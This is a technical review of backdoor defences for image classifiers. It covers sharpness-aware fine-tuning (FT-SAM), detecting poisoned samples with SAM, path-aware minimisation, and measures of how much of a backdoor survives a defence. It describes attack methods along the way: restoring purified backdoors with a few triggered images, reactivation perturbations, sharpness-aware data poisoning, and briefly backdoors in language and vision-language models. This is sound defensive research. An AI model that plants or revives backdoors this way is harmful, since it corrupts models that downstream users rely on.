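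High directional sharpness isn't specific to backdoors either. It was about six times as high in a model trained with 10% wrong labels as in a clean one. Even two models trained on clean data differed by a factor of five (5.7 with ordinary training and 1.1 with SAM), which is more than the gap between the clean ResNet-18 and the one with the BadNets backdoor. A model can be sharp for many reasons, so making it flatter won't necessarily affect a backdoor.

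Tan and colleagues' comparison supports the first half of the explanation, that backdoored models tend to be sharper. They don't remove any backdoors, so they add no evidence beyond Karim and colleagues' ablation on the second half, that flattening removes the backdoor.

### Moving the features

Removing the backdoor may only require changing the weights enough from the values they had after training on the attacker's data. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They split the network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear classifier, which turns the features into class scores.

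When an attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, the features of triggered images formed a group well apart from those of clean images. Retraining the final classifier was then enough to break the link between the trigger and the target class. At 1%, the two groups of features were mixed together, and retraining the classifier no longer worked.

To test whether larger changes in the features would help, Min and colleagues tried two modified forms of fine-tuning at poisoning ratios of 1% and 0.5%. FE-tuning concentrates on the feature extractor, while FT-init gives the classifier new random weights before fine-tuning. They report that, compared with earlier fine-tuning methods, FE-tuning reduced ASR by 77.70% on average and FT-init by 35.61%. FT-init reduced it less because, at low poisoning ratios, it still didn't shift the features of triggered images far enough.

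Their final method, feature shift tuning, fine-tunes for ten epochs while pushing the classifier's weights away from their original values. The feature extractor then has to adapt to the changed classifier to keep recognising clean images, and keeping the trigger's features does not help it do that.

This mechanism does not require smaller weights. For example, a classifier's weights can move from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$, which is perpendicular to the original and has the same norm of 5.

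FT-SAM fits this account reasonably well. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of a Blended model with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane. After ordinary fine-tuning, the triggered images still formed a tight cluster. After FT-SAM, they were spread out among the clean images. The account could also explain why plain SAM and the L2 penalty work, since both keep changing the weights when ordinary fine-tuning stalls. But the features of the triggered images would also scatter if something else had removed the backdoor.

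The account predicts that backdoors are easy to remove at a poisoning ratio of 10%, but ordinary fine-tuning failed against Blended, LF and SSBA at that ratio in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The two groups may have fine-tuned with different settings, which would matter if removal depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights.

However, the distance the weights move can't alone explain why the backdoor is removed. Which weights move, and in which direction, seems to matter more. Karim and colleagues also ran their fast method without the term that holds important weights in place. The weights moved more, but average ASR barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.4%, while ACC fell from 89.6% to 86.9%.

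### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the norm explanation directly by undoing the shrinkage. After FT-SAM, they would scale each neuron's weights back to their old length and keep the new direction:

$$w_k^{\text{restored}} = \frac{\|w_k^{\text{before}}\|_2}{\|w_k^{\text{after}}\|_2}\; w_k^{\text{after}} .$$

If FT-SAM changed a filter from $(6, 8)$ to $(4, 3)$, restoring its old norm would give $(8, 6)$. The opposite hybrid, $(3, 4)$, has the old direction and the new norm. If the smaller norms removed the backdoor, ASR should rise again in the restored model and stay low in the opposite hybrid. If the new directions removed it, the results should be reversed. Zhu and colleagues don't report such a test, although it needs no new training and only the two sets of weights they already had.

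Batch normalisation complicates this test. In normal use it relies on means and standard deviations stored during training, so the researchers would have to recalculate these on clean images after rescaling. Rescaling filters that feed straight into batch normalisation would then have no effect on the output, so testing them would provide no new information. The test would be informative for the second convolution in each block of PreAct-ResNet18 and for the final classifier. A thorough version would also restore the learned scales in batch normalisation.

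Restoring the norms afterwards might also harm clean accuracy, which would make a change in ASR hard to interpret. To avoid this, one could reset every neuron to its original norm after each step of FT-SAM, so that the rest of the network adapts during fine-tuning. If this still removed the backdoor, it would have done so without shrinking the norms.

Another test would leave SAM out and shrink only the neurons with high trigger-activated change (TAC), by the same percentage as FT-SAM did. Pruning studies have shown that deleting suspect neurons can remove a backdoor, and the *BadNets* experiment showed that enlarging trigger neurons by hand strengthens one. Neither shows whether the partial shrinkage seen under FT-SAM is enough to remove a backdoor. As a control, the test would then shrink an equal number of low-TAC neurons with similar norms by the same percentage. A fall in ASR there would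 come from weakening the network in general.

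## What happens when SAM is run on the poisoned data itself?

Training on the poisoned data with SAM strengthens the backdoor instead of weakening it, but this can still help a defender. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch with SAM on data that included poisoned images. The neurons that respond to the trigger responded more strongly than after ordinary training and had larger weight norms, whereas FT-SAM makes these norms smaller. Zhang and colleagues use the stronger backdoor to find the poisoned images, which the defender can then delete before training a new model on the rest.

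### Why a stronger backdoor is easier to find

Many methods for finding poisoned images first train a model on the suspect data so that it learns the backdoor, then examine the model's features for each image. A real airplane and a dog with a white square both carry the label "airplane", but the network recognises them differently, so their features may form two groups.

Poisoned and clean images are harder to tell apart when the attack is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on the white-square and Blended attacks and scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was about 0.98 with strong versions of the attacks, but fell to about 0.7 when they lowered the poisoning ratio from 5% to 1% and halved the strength of the blended picture.

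They then trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with various attacks at poisoning ratios of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. For each model they averaged the two highest values of trigger-activated change (TAC) and compared the result with the detectors' AUC. The correlation was 0.71, so TAC accounts for about half of the variation in AUC. However, a higher poisoning ratio also gives the detector more poisoned images, so the correlation doesn't show that raising TAC alone would improve detection. Training with SAM tests this more directly, because the dataset stays the same.

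### Train with SAM, rescale, then detect

The defender first trains a model on the poisoned dataset with plain SAM and a radius of 0.1. They then extract each image's features $g$ and rescale them:

$$g^s = \Sigma^{-1/2} P\, g .$$

$P$ projects the features onto the directions in which they vary most. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of features from images that are known or likely to be clean, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ evens out how much clean images vary in each direction. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and a poisoned image lies 5 units from the average in both. After rescaling, it lies 0.5 units from the average in the first direction and 5 in the second, so it stands out in the second. Zhang and colleagues added this step because SAM also spread out the features of clean images within each class.

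Finally, the defender gives the rescaled features to an existing detector. The defender no longer needs the SAM-trained model at that point, and deploying it would be unwise because it contains the backdoor.

The method needs some clean images for reference. Zhang and colleagues took 250 per class from the test set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10, the same number FT-SAM uses in its main experiments.

### What the detectors gained

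They tested the method with five detectors against ten attacks, each poisoning 5% of the data. Activation clustering sorts the features into groups. Spectral signatures, Spectre and Beatrix look for images with unusual features. SCAn also examines the features, but has to identify the attacker's target class. The table gives averages over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. "Found" is the share of poisoned images the detector flags, and "false alarms" is the share of clean images it flags.

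| Detector | Found, ordinary training (%) | Found, SAM and rescaling (%) | False alarms, ordinary training (%) | False alarms, SAM and rescaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | 42.3 | 72.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| SCAn | 84.2 | 87.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Spectral signatures | 58.9 | 83.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Activation clustering | 67.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Beatrix | 13.6 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

The five detectors find, on average, 34.38 percentage points more of the poisoned images (34.3 in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper). Beatrix gains 85.5 points, which accounts for about half of that average. The other four detectors gain an average of 21.6 points.

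Beatrix gained so much partly because it started so low. Without SAM, it flagged 5% of clean images under every attack, and under six of the ten it found between 1.2% and 6.2% of the poisoned ones, about as many as picking images at random would find. SCAn gained only 3.2 points because it already found over 92% of the poisoned images in eight of the ten attacks. Most of its gain came from WaNet, where its detection rate rose from 66.3% to 90.1%. With or without SAM, it found none of the poisoned images in the attack that shifts every label to the next class, because that attack has no single target class to identify.

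Part of the improvement came from rescaling, which the detectors in the ordinary runs did not use. Zhang and colleagues tested SAM and rescaling separately in a few cases. Against the Blended attack, Beatrix detected 5.0% of the poisoned images with neither, 27.1% with rescaling alone, 79.8% with SAM alone and 99.8% with both. With spectral signatures, the figures were 32.9%, 60.4%, 90.6% and 94.6%. SAM contributed more than rescaling in these tests.

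The detectors also did better on the second dataset in the main paper, with gains of 53.8 points for Beatrix, 34.1 for activation clustering and 8.1 for SCAn. The 2024 version is inconsistent about which dataset this is. The table's caption names Tiny ImageNet, but the text refers to these as GTSRB results and places the Tiny ImageNet results in the supplement, so GTSRB is more likely.

### More false alarms and missed images

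SAM improves activation clustering most against attacks that it misses after ordinary training, but it also causes more false alarms. The share of poisoned images found rose from 2.3% to 98.8% against Blended and from 1.5% to 97.1% against Adap-Blend, an attack that makes poisoned images resemble clean ones in feature space. Against the single-target white square, which activation clustering already detected well, SAM made it worse. The share of poisoned images found fell slightly, from 96.8% to 95.4%, while the share of clean images flagged rose from 0.1% to 13.3%. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, that means discarding about 6,300 clean images to remove about 2,400 poisoned ones, compared with about 50 clean images after ordinary training.

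At a very low poisoning ratio of 0.1%, or 50 images, the method found less than 60% of the poisoned images on average. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacks mostly fail at this ratio, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 31.8%, so the model has no fully formed backdoor for SAM to strengthen.

Even a 95.4% detection rate on 2,500 poisoned images leaves about 115 in the data, more than twice as many as in the 0.1% experiment. The missed images might still plant a partly working backdoor in the next model. The main results give the share of images found but omit the ASR of a model trained on the remaining data, which a defender would care about most.

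Yan and You (2026), in *Backdoor poisoned sample detection via reverse forgetting*, widen the gap between clean and poisoned images without SAM. They make the model quickly forget the clean majority while it keeps learning from suspicious images, then use the uncertainty of its predictions to separate the two groups. They report finding 99.28% of poisoned images on average, with a false alarm rate of 0.06%, across four well-known attacks. The two methods' averages cover different attacks, so they don't show which method is better.

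### What SAM does to the backdoor neurons

The highest TAC values were much higher after SAM than after ordinary training, while low values sometimes fell. Zhang and colleagues also found that in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the neurons with high TAC had larger weight norms under SAM, and across all neurons the largest norms grew the most.

Two models trained from scratch don't necessarily have matching neurons, so the comparison pairs neurons that have the same rank by TAC or by norm. It shows that the most responsive neurons in one model respond more than those in the other, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron grew.

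The features of poisoned images also moved further from those of clean images in the target class. The silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart, rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for the white square and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA. Together with the detection results, this is better evidence than the weight norms that what the network computes has changed.

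Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation in the form of a proposition about a very small case: a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, two classes, one poisoned example $\tilde x$ with the target label 0, and one training step. The network's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{relu}(w_j\cdot x),$$

and a negative output means class 0. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight $a_j$ therefore pushes the prediction toward the attacker's target. Let $z_j$ be the neuron's output for the poisoned example, $p$ the probability that the network gives to the other class, and $\nabla f$ the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The proposition states that a SAM step raises an active neuron's response to the example more than an ordinary step does if

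$$a_j < -\frac{z_j}{(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2}\,.$$

The condition follows from what SAM's uphill move does. The ordinary gradient for $w_j$ is $p\,a_j\tilde x$. Moving uphill makes the network less sure of the target label, which raises $p$ by about $\rho\,p(1-p)\|\nabla f\|_2$ and makes the gradient larger. It also raises $a_j$ by $\rho\,z_j/\|\nabla f\|_2$, which brings a negative $a_j$ closer to zero and makes the gradient smaller. For a small radius, the new gradient is approximately

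$$p\,a_j\tilde x \;+\; \rho\,p\left[(1-p)\,\|\nabla f\|_2\,a_j + \frac{z_j}{\|\nabla f\|_2}\right]\tilde x .$$

The descent step subtracts this, so when the bracket is negative, the neuron's response grows more than it would under ordinary training. Rearranging that inequality gives the condition. Andriushchenko and colleagues found the term with $z_j$, which lowers the input of every active neuron.

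Suppose the example has length 1 and two neurons both output 1 for it, with outgoing weights of −2 and −0.1. The network's output is −2.1, so $p$ is about 0.11, $\|\nabla f\|_2^2$ is 6.01, and the threshold is about −0.19. Only the neuron with $a_j = -2$ meets the condition. With a radius of 0.1, SAM moves that neuron's weights about 21% further than ordinary descent would, and the other neuron's about 27% less far. This matches the TAC measurements, where strong responses grew and weak ones sometimes shrank.

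However, the derivation does not depend on a trigger. A clean image with the same label leads to the same condition, so SAM would also strengthen neurons that recognise real airplanes. Zhang and colleagues argue that neurons that meet this condition are backdoor neurons, but the proposition shows only that they push strongly toward the target label. The proposition also assumes that the poisoned example alone determines the perturbation. In real training, the whole batch determines it, and at 5% poisoning about 19 in 20 images in the batch are clean.

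In this small network, the extra push that strengthens a neuron's response also increases its weight norm. The push moves $w_j$ toward $\tilde x$, and since an active neuron's weight vector already points partly in that direction, the vector gets longer. This doesn't hold in a network where batch normalisation cancels the effect of that length.

### Why the norms rise here but fall under FT-SAM

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. Their loss includes poisoned images, while FT-SAM's includes only clean ones. This explanation is plausible because SAM lowers the loss at the worst nearby weights. When the loss includes poisoned images, a small change to the weights can make a model with a fragile trigger response miss the attacker's label, which raises the loss. A stronger response withstands the change and keeps the loss low. When all the images are clean, the model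 can lose its trigger response without raising the loss.

But the data are only one of several differences between the CIFAR-10 experiments:

| | FT-SAM | SAM on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the loss | 2,500 clean images | The whole training set, including poisoned images |
| Starting weights | A backdoored model | A new, untrained model |
| Type of SAM and radius | Adaptive, 2 | Plain, 0.1 |
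| Network | PreAct-ResNet18 | ResNet-18 |
| Norms compared with | The same model before fine-tuning | A separate model trained without SAM |

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report an experiment that changes only the data. Some of the other differences between their experiments can't explain the opposite effects on the backdoor. Plain SAM also removed backdoors when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images, so removal doesn't depend on the adaptive rule. FT-SAM also worked on VGG19-BN, in which batch normalisation follows every convolution, so removal doesn't depend on the pre-activation design either. The main remaining candidates are the data and the starting weights, and it is clearer how the data would cause the difference.

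The opposite changes in norm are harder to attribute, because the norm of the last convolution has a different effect in each network. In a standard ResNet-18, the last convolution feeds straight into batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of each filter's length. In PreAct-ResNet18, the last convolution's output is first added to the shortcut, as in the code in Olympus, a public collection of machine-learning models. Some public versions then apply batch normalisation to the sum, but a filter's length still affects how much it contributes relative to the shortcut.

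So the smaller norms in PreAct-ResNet18 could weaken a neuron's signal, but the larger norms in ResNet-18 can't strengthen one by themselves. SAM also tends to increase the norms of filters that feed into batch normalisation, whether or not the data are poisoned, as the derivation showed. Some of the growth Zhang and colleagues saw might therefore appear in a model trained with SAM on clean data. The derivation doesn't explain why norms grew most in neurons with high TAC, although filters with larger gradients would grow faster.

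Larger filter norms could also explain some of the rise in TAC, if Zhang and colleagues measured it before batch normalisation. The separation between features is less likely to be explained this way, since the features come from the end of the network.

A better-controlled test would be to fine-tune two copies of one backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 with the same form of SAM, radius and number of steps. The first run would use clean images, and the second would use the same number of images, some of them poisoned. If the data cause the reversal, the backdoor neurons' norms should fall in the first run and rise in the second. Training ResNet-18 on clean data with and without SAM would show how much of the growth happens without a backdoor.

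Flatness doesn't always help a backdoor, even when the model is trained on poisoned data. Karim and colleagues added a flatness penalty during such training, and it weakened the white-square attack. Their penalty is not SAM, though, and it may simply have been strong enough to interfere with learning the trigger.

### Why SAM resists random wrong labels

SAM training makes backdoors stronger but helps considerably against another kind of bad data. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and trained a ResNet-18. The best test accuracy was 52.48% with ordinary training and 69.47% with SAM. (Both numbers are low for CIFAR-10, partly because they used no data augmentation, such as flipped or cropped copies of the images.)

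The experiments used 1-SAM, a version of SAM that computes a separate perturbation for each image instead of one for the whole batch. Batch normalisation makes 1-SAM unstable, so the networks used layer normalisation instead, which normalises each image's values independently of the other images. The accuracies are the highest reached during training rather than the final ones. A network usually learns the correctly labelled images first and memorises the wrong labels later, so its test accuracy rises and then falls. SAM lets it learn more of the correctly labelled images before the memorising starts.

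In a linear model, the reason is that SAM gives more weight to images that the model already classifies as labelled. Let $z$ be the margin, which is large when the model confidently agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. Baek and colleagues show that SAM multiplies an image's gradient by

$$\frac{\sigma(-z + \rho\|x\|_2)}{\sigma(-z)}, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

With $\rho\|x\|_2 = 1$, SAM multiplies the gradient of an image with margin $z = 4$ by about 2.6, and that of an image with $z = -1$ by only 1.2. Early in training, the correctly labelled images mostly have the larger margins, so SAM keeps them influential for longer.

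This reweighting also occurs in deep networks, but it was not the main cause there. An image's gradient is the product of two factors: how wrong the prediction is and how the output changes with the weights. Baek and colleagues applied SAM's perturbation to only one factor at a time. Perturbing only the first gave 54.13% accuracy, barely better than ordinary training, while perturbing only the second gave 69.17%, almost as good as full SAM.

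For a two-layer linear network, they proved that this part of SAM acts approximately like a penalty on the last layer's weights and on the values that feed into them. In the ResNet-18, SAM also made these weights and values much smaller. Adding such a penalty to ordinary training raised accuracy to 60.8%, a gain about half as large as SAM's. The smaller weights are in the final classifier, so a single model trained with SAM could have both these and the larger convolutional filters that Zhang and colleagues found.

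*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) instead attributes the benefit to smaller gradients from the mislabelled images, and proposes a method, SANER, that reduces them further. In both accounts, SAM slows memorisation of labels that don't fit the rest of the data.

### Why this doesn't protect against a backdoor

Unlike random wrong labels, a trigger is a pattern that a network can learn early. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *CSC* that poisoned images form isolated clusters in feature space early in training, and that the trigger acts as a dominant feature. The defence ABL relies on a similar observation, that models learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task.

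If the model fits poisoned images early, SAM should treat them like correctly labelled ones. In the linear model, a poisoned image with a margin of 4 gets the same 2.6-fold increase as a clean image with that margin. Nobody in these studies measured the weights that SAM gives to poisoned images, so this is an inference, but it fits the stronger trigger responses that Zhang and colleagues report. Stopping early would not help either. It works against random labels because the best stopping point comes before the network memorises them, but the network may already have learned the trigger by then.

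Clean-label attacks give SAM even less to resist, since every label is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. With SAM and rescaling, the share of poisoned images detected rose from 0% to 100% for activation clustering and from 2.2% to 99.9% for Beatrix, but only from 40.5% to 47.8% for spectral signatures. These detectors work only if the model represents poisoned images differently from clean ones, so the results suggest that SAM made the model more sensitive to the trigger. They don't directly measure how SAM affected the attack's success rate.

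For untargeted poisoning, SAM's effect probably depends on how the attacker chooses the labels. Baek and colleagues tested what is essentially random flipping, so SAM should limit the damage in that case. They did not test wrong labels that follow a pattern. If an attacker relabels most trucks as cars, for example, the network would learn the wrong label first because it is now the majority label for trucks.

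Attackers can also use sharpness to design poisoned data. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He et al., 2024) optimises poisoned data against an approximation of the worst model that retraining might produce, so that the attack depends less on the victim's starting weights, training algorithm or network. It reports that this strengthens several types of poisoning, but it does not test whether training with SAM protects the victim. *BAD-BOOM*, an attack on language models in which the attacker controls training, flattens the loss mainly along the directions in weight space that matter most to the backdoor, to make the backdoor more resilient.

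## Is the backdoor gone after SAM fine-tuning, or only inactive?

FT-SAM left an average ASR below 3%, but ASR measures only how often the target class gets the highest score when the original trigger is present. For example, a backdoored model might rate a dog image with the trigger as 99% airplane before the defence, and as 45% airplane and 50% dog afterwards. If every image turned out like this, ASR would be 0%, although much of the trigger's effect would remain.

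A model can also keep the neurons that detect the trigger and lose only their link to the target class. Let the score for that class be $ah$, where $h$ is a neuron's response to the trigger and $a$ is its outgoing weight. If fine-tuning reduces $a$ to zero, the trigger has no effect. One training step on a triggered image with the attacker's label then raises $a$ in proportion to $h$, and therefore the score in proportion to $h^2$. If the neuron still responds with $h = 5$, that step raises the score 2,500 times as much as it would with $h = 0.1$. So one way to test how much of a backdoor is left is to measure how quickly the model relearns it.

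### Relearning from a handful of images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran this test on CIFAR-10 models that various defences had purified. They trained each model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The original attack used 2,500 such images.

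The table gives averages over four attacks on ResNet-18: BadNets (with a small checkerboard patch), Blended (with a random-noise pattern), SSBA and the label-consistent attack. BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Exact purification does the same with the real trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

| Model | ASR before retraining (%) | ASR after retraining (%) |
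|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| i-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |

After FT-SAM, the attack success rate (ASR) returned to 100% for BadNets with five triggered images, 97.9% for the label-consistent attack with two, 72.2% for SSBA with ten and 78.9% for Blended with one. With the same images, the model that never had a backdoor reached at most 8.1%, so something from the original attack must have survived in the purified models.

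The size of the head start varies. After retraining, FT-SAM's average ASR was about 57% on each of two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. For the label-consistent attack on DenseNet-161, the ASR was only 12.2%, compared with 4.4% for the clean model. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where Min and colleagues used 10 to 35 triggered images, FT-SAM's ASR was about 90% and 87% respectively.

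They also ran FT-SAM with milder settings than its designers used, with a radius of 1 instead of 2 and 20 epochs instead of 100. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, this version failed to remove the Blended backdoor at all. The full procedure might leave less of the backdoor behind, but it would have to do much better to match the clean model.

Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images low because ten images with the BadNets patch would already have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. Any model learns a backdoor from enough poisoned images, so the test is informative only when there are too few for a clean model to learn it.

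Exact purification is a less straightforward comparison than the clean model. It teaches the model to ignore the trigger by training it on triggered images with their correct labels. The model could then resist relearning the backdoor even if some of its neurons still detect the trigger.

### The path back to the backdoored weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of a purified one, $W_1$:

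$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1 .$$

The interpolated model is the backdoored model at $t = 0$, the purified model at $t = 1$, and the average of their weights at $t = 0.5$. Attack success rate (ASR) was then measured at points along this straight line.

ASR is low near the purified end and high near the backdoored end, and it changes steeply in between, at a point that differs between defences. For the usual defences, ASR passed 20% before the backdoored weights made up much more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored weights made up over 80%.

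Min and colleagues conclude that the usual defences stop too early. These defences reach weights at which the trigger no longer works, but moving a short way back toward the backdoored weights makes it work again. Accuracy on clean images hardly changes along the line between the two sets of weights, which would explain why fine-tuning on clean images doesn't push the model further from the backdoored weights.

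However, retraining need not follow a straight line, so these measurements only show that the explanation is plausible. A better test is to deliberately move the model further from the backdoored weights and see whether it then relearns the backdoor more slowly.

### Path-aware minimisation

Path-aware minimisation (PAM) is the defence that Min and colleagues built to do this. Like SAM, it computes the gradient at displaced weights and applies it to the current ones. The displacement is

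$$\epsilon_{\text{PAM}} = \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2},$$

where $W$ is the current weights and $W_0$ is the backdoored model the defender started with. If $W_0 = (4, 3)$ and $W = (1, -1)$, the difference is $(3, 4)$, with length 5. With $\rho = 0.5$, PAM computes its gradient at $(1.3, -0.6)$.

SAM would move the same distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the gradient were $(0, 1)$, SAM would use the point $(1, -0.5)$. SAM's direction depends on the images in the current batch and may be unrelated to the backdoor, whereas PAM's direction always leads back to the backdoored model. PAM also needs only one gradient per step, because the defender already knows both sets of weights.

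An example with one weight shows why this leaves a safety margin. Suppose the backdoored model has $w = 1$, and the loss on correctly labelled triggered images is $(w - 0.4)^2$ above 0.4 and zero below it. Ordinary descent approaches 0.4 and stops. PAM with $\rho = 0.5$ uses the gradient at $w + 0.5$, so it continues until $w$ is about −0.1. If later training moves both weights back towards 1 by 0.3, the weight from ordinary descent reaches 0.7, where the trigger has an effect again, while the PAM weight reaches 0.2, where it doesn't.

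The example requires images on which the backdoor raises the loss. It doesn't raise the loss on clean images, so PAM trains on a mixture of clean images and images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF.

On the four CIFAR-10 attacks in the table above, PAM left an average ASR of 2.2%, which rose to only 4.6% after retraining. The reconstructed triggers can't explain this result by themselves, because BTI-DBF uses them too and its ASR returned to 92.1%. When Min and colleagues combined the triggers with SAM, the ASR after retraining was still above 92% for all four attacks. Keeping the ASR low after retraining seems to depend on the direction of the displacement, which supports their account of the path.

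A larger $\rho$ gives more protection but lowers accuracy. Against Blended, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 0.3%, while accuracy before retraining fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. On average across the attacks, PAM lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10, three on CIFAR-100 and five on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks. A defender would not know the attack and would have to choose $\rho$ by watching clean accuracy.

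PAM did much worse in a later test by another group. Zhenqian Zhu, Luping Wei and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on the same dataset and type of network in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). Average ASR was 12.9% after PAM and 45.2% after retraining, and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.1%. For BadNets, ASR rose from 0% to 58.1%, whereas Min and colleagues had reported 3.9%. Zhu's group was promoting a rival defence, which had an ASR of 12.5% after retraining, and did not test FT-SAM.

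They blame PAM's dependence on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when the backdoor's features overlap with those of ordinary images. But even after their own version of exact purification, the model relearned one such attack, Refool, to 70.8%, so knowing the trigger does not always prevent fast relearning.

### Measuring what remains

Relearning checks how the model behaves after someone has changed it. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) presents a measure for examining the inside of the defended model without changing it, called the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). Mingli Zhu and Baoyuan Wu also helped design FT-SAM.

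They first use trigger-activated change (TAC) to pick out the backdoor neurons in each layer of the original backdoored model. They then record how the same neurons respond to triggered images in the defended model and in a clean one. A standard similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares each set of responses with those of the backdoored model. If $S_D$ is the score for the defended model and $S_C$ the score for the clean one, then over $N$ layers

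$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_D^{(l)} - S_C^{(l)}}{1 - S_C^{(l)}} .$$

The clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. If a defended model has a similarity of 0.7 to the backdoored model in some layer and the clean model has 0.4, that layer contributes $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues point out that the coefficient is negative when the defended model resembles the backdoored model less than the clean model does.

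Zhu, Liang and Wu found that some of the backdoor remained in every defended model. The BEC was relatively low for FT-SAM, i-BAU and SAU (which trains the model on adversarial examples), but notably high for feature shift tuning. The researchers suggest that feature shift tuning mainly resets the final classifier, which breaks the link to the target class but leaves the earlier neurons much as they were.

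They then used the defended model's weights, without changing them, to search for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. In seven attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, FT-SAM had cut average ASR to 4.35%. With the altered triggers it rose to 95.97%, almost the same as for feature shift tuning (96.49%). FT-SAM therefore had little protection against reactivation despite its relatively low BEC, even though Zhu, Liang and Wu report that BEC and reactivation are strongly correlated for most attacks. Each correlation is based on only a few defences.

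Altered triggers are weaker evidence of a surviving backdoor than fast relearning is, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any classifier. In the same test, such changes had an ASR of 85.00% on a clean CIFAR-10 model, so most of the 95.97% ASR on defended models could come from this general vulnerability. The gap between defended and clean models was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR averaged 71.0% on defended models and 39.8% on clean ones.

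In their conference slides, Zhu, Liang and Wu answer this objection by comparing the original backdoor, the reactivated one, and a general adversarial pattern that doesn't use the trigger. They report that the original and reactivated backdoors activate the model in very similar ways, and that the general pattern works differently. They also found a successful pattern faster when they started from the original trigger. Both findings suggest that some of the old mechanism is involved, but they don't show how much of the ASR that mechanism accounts for.

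### Smaller norms and a recoverable backdoor

FT-SAM lowered weight norms in PreAct-ResNet18, and Zhu, Liang and Wu reactivated backdoors in PreAct-ResNet18 models fine-tuned with FT-SAM. So a model can probably have smaller norms and still contain a recoverable backdoor. Nobody has shown both in the same model, because Zhu, Liang and Wu don't report weight norms for the models they attacked, and neither do Min and colleagues.

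The two could coexist because CKA, in its usual linear form, ignores changes in overall scale. If every backdoor neuron in a layer responds half as strongly to every image, the pattern of responses is the same as before, so BEC would not change. Later training could also amplify the weakened signals in the next layer without restoring the neurons' norms.

Pruning neurons based on their weights doesn't seem to prevent relearning either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested channel-Lipschitzness pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. After pruning, 50 poisoned samples were enough to bring back a high ASR. The paper's own defence, which removes particular directions from the weights, slowed relearning substantially. The comparison did not include a model that never had a backdoor, so it's unclear how many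 samples a clean model would have needed to reach the same ASR.

Measuring norms and TAC before and after retraining would help show whether smaller norms keep the backdoor inactive. If they do, the norms of high-TAC neurons should rise again as ASR returns. If ASR returns while the norms stay low, something else was suppressing the backdoor. Min and colleagues did not report either quantity after retraining, although their experiment produced all the models needed.

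### Does the attacker have enough access?

An attacker may not need direct access to the purified model to bring the backdoor back. Min and colleagues accept that an attacker who changes the model's weights directly is unrealistic. But people often fine-tune a downloaded model on new data, and an attacker who gets a few triggered images into that data could restore the backdoor. Five triggered images in 1,000 were enough for BadNets after FT-SAM. The experiments don't show whether further training on purely clean data would do the same, since the retraining set always contained triggered images.

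An attacker may also be able to reactivate the backdoor without changing the model. Min and colleagues' second attack adds a small perturbation to each triggered image, which raised ASR by an average of 66 percentage points across five defences. The perturbations rarely worked on a clean model, partly because the method penalises perturbations that fool an exactly purified model.

The paper describes this attack as needing only queries, in which the attacker submits images and sees the model's outputs. However, preparing the attack requires retraining a copy of the purified model, which takes access to its weights. An attacker without the weights could prepare the attack on a model purified with a different defence. Attacks prepared this way had an average success rate of 32.1%.

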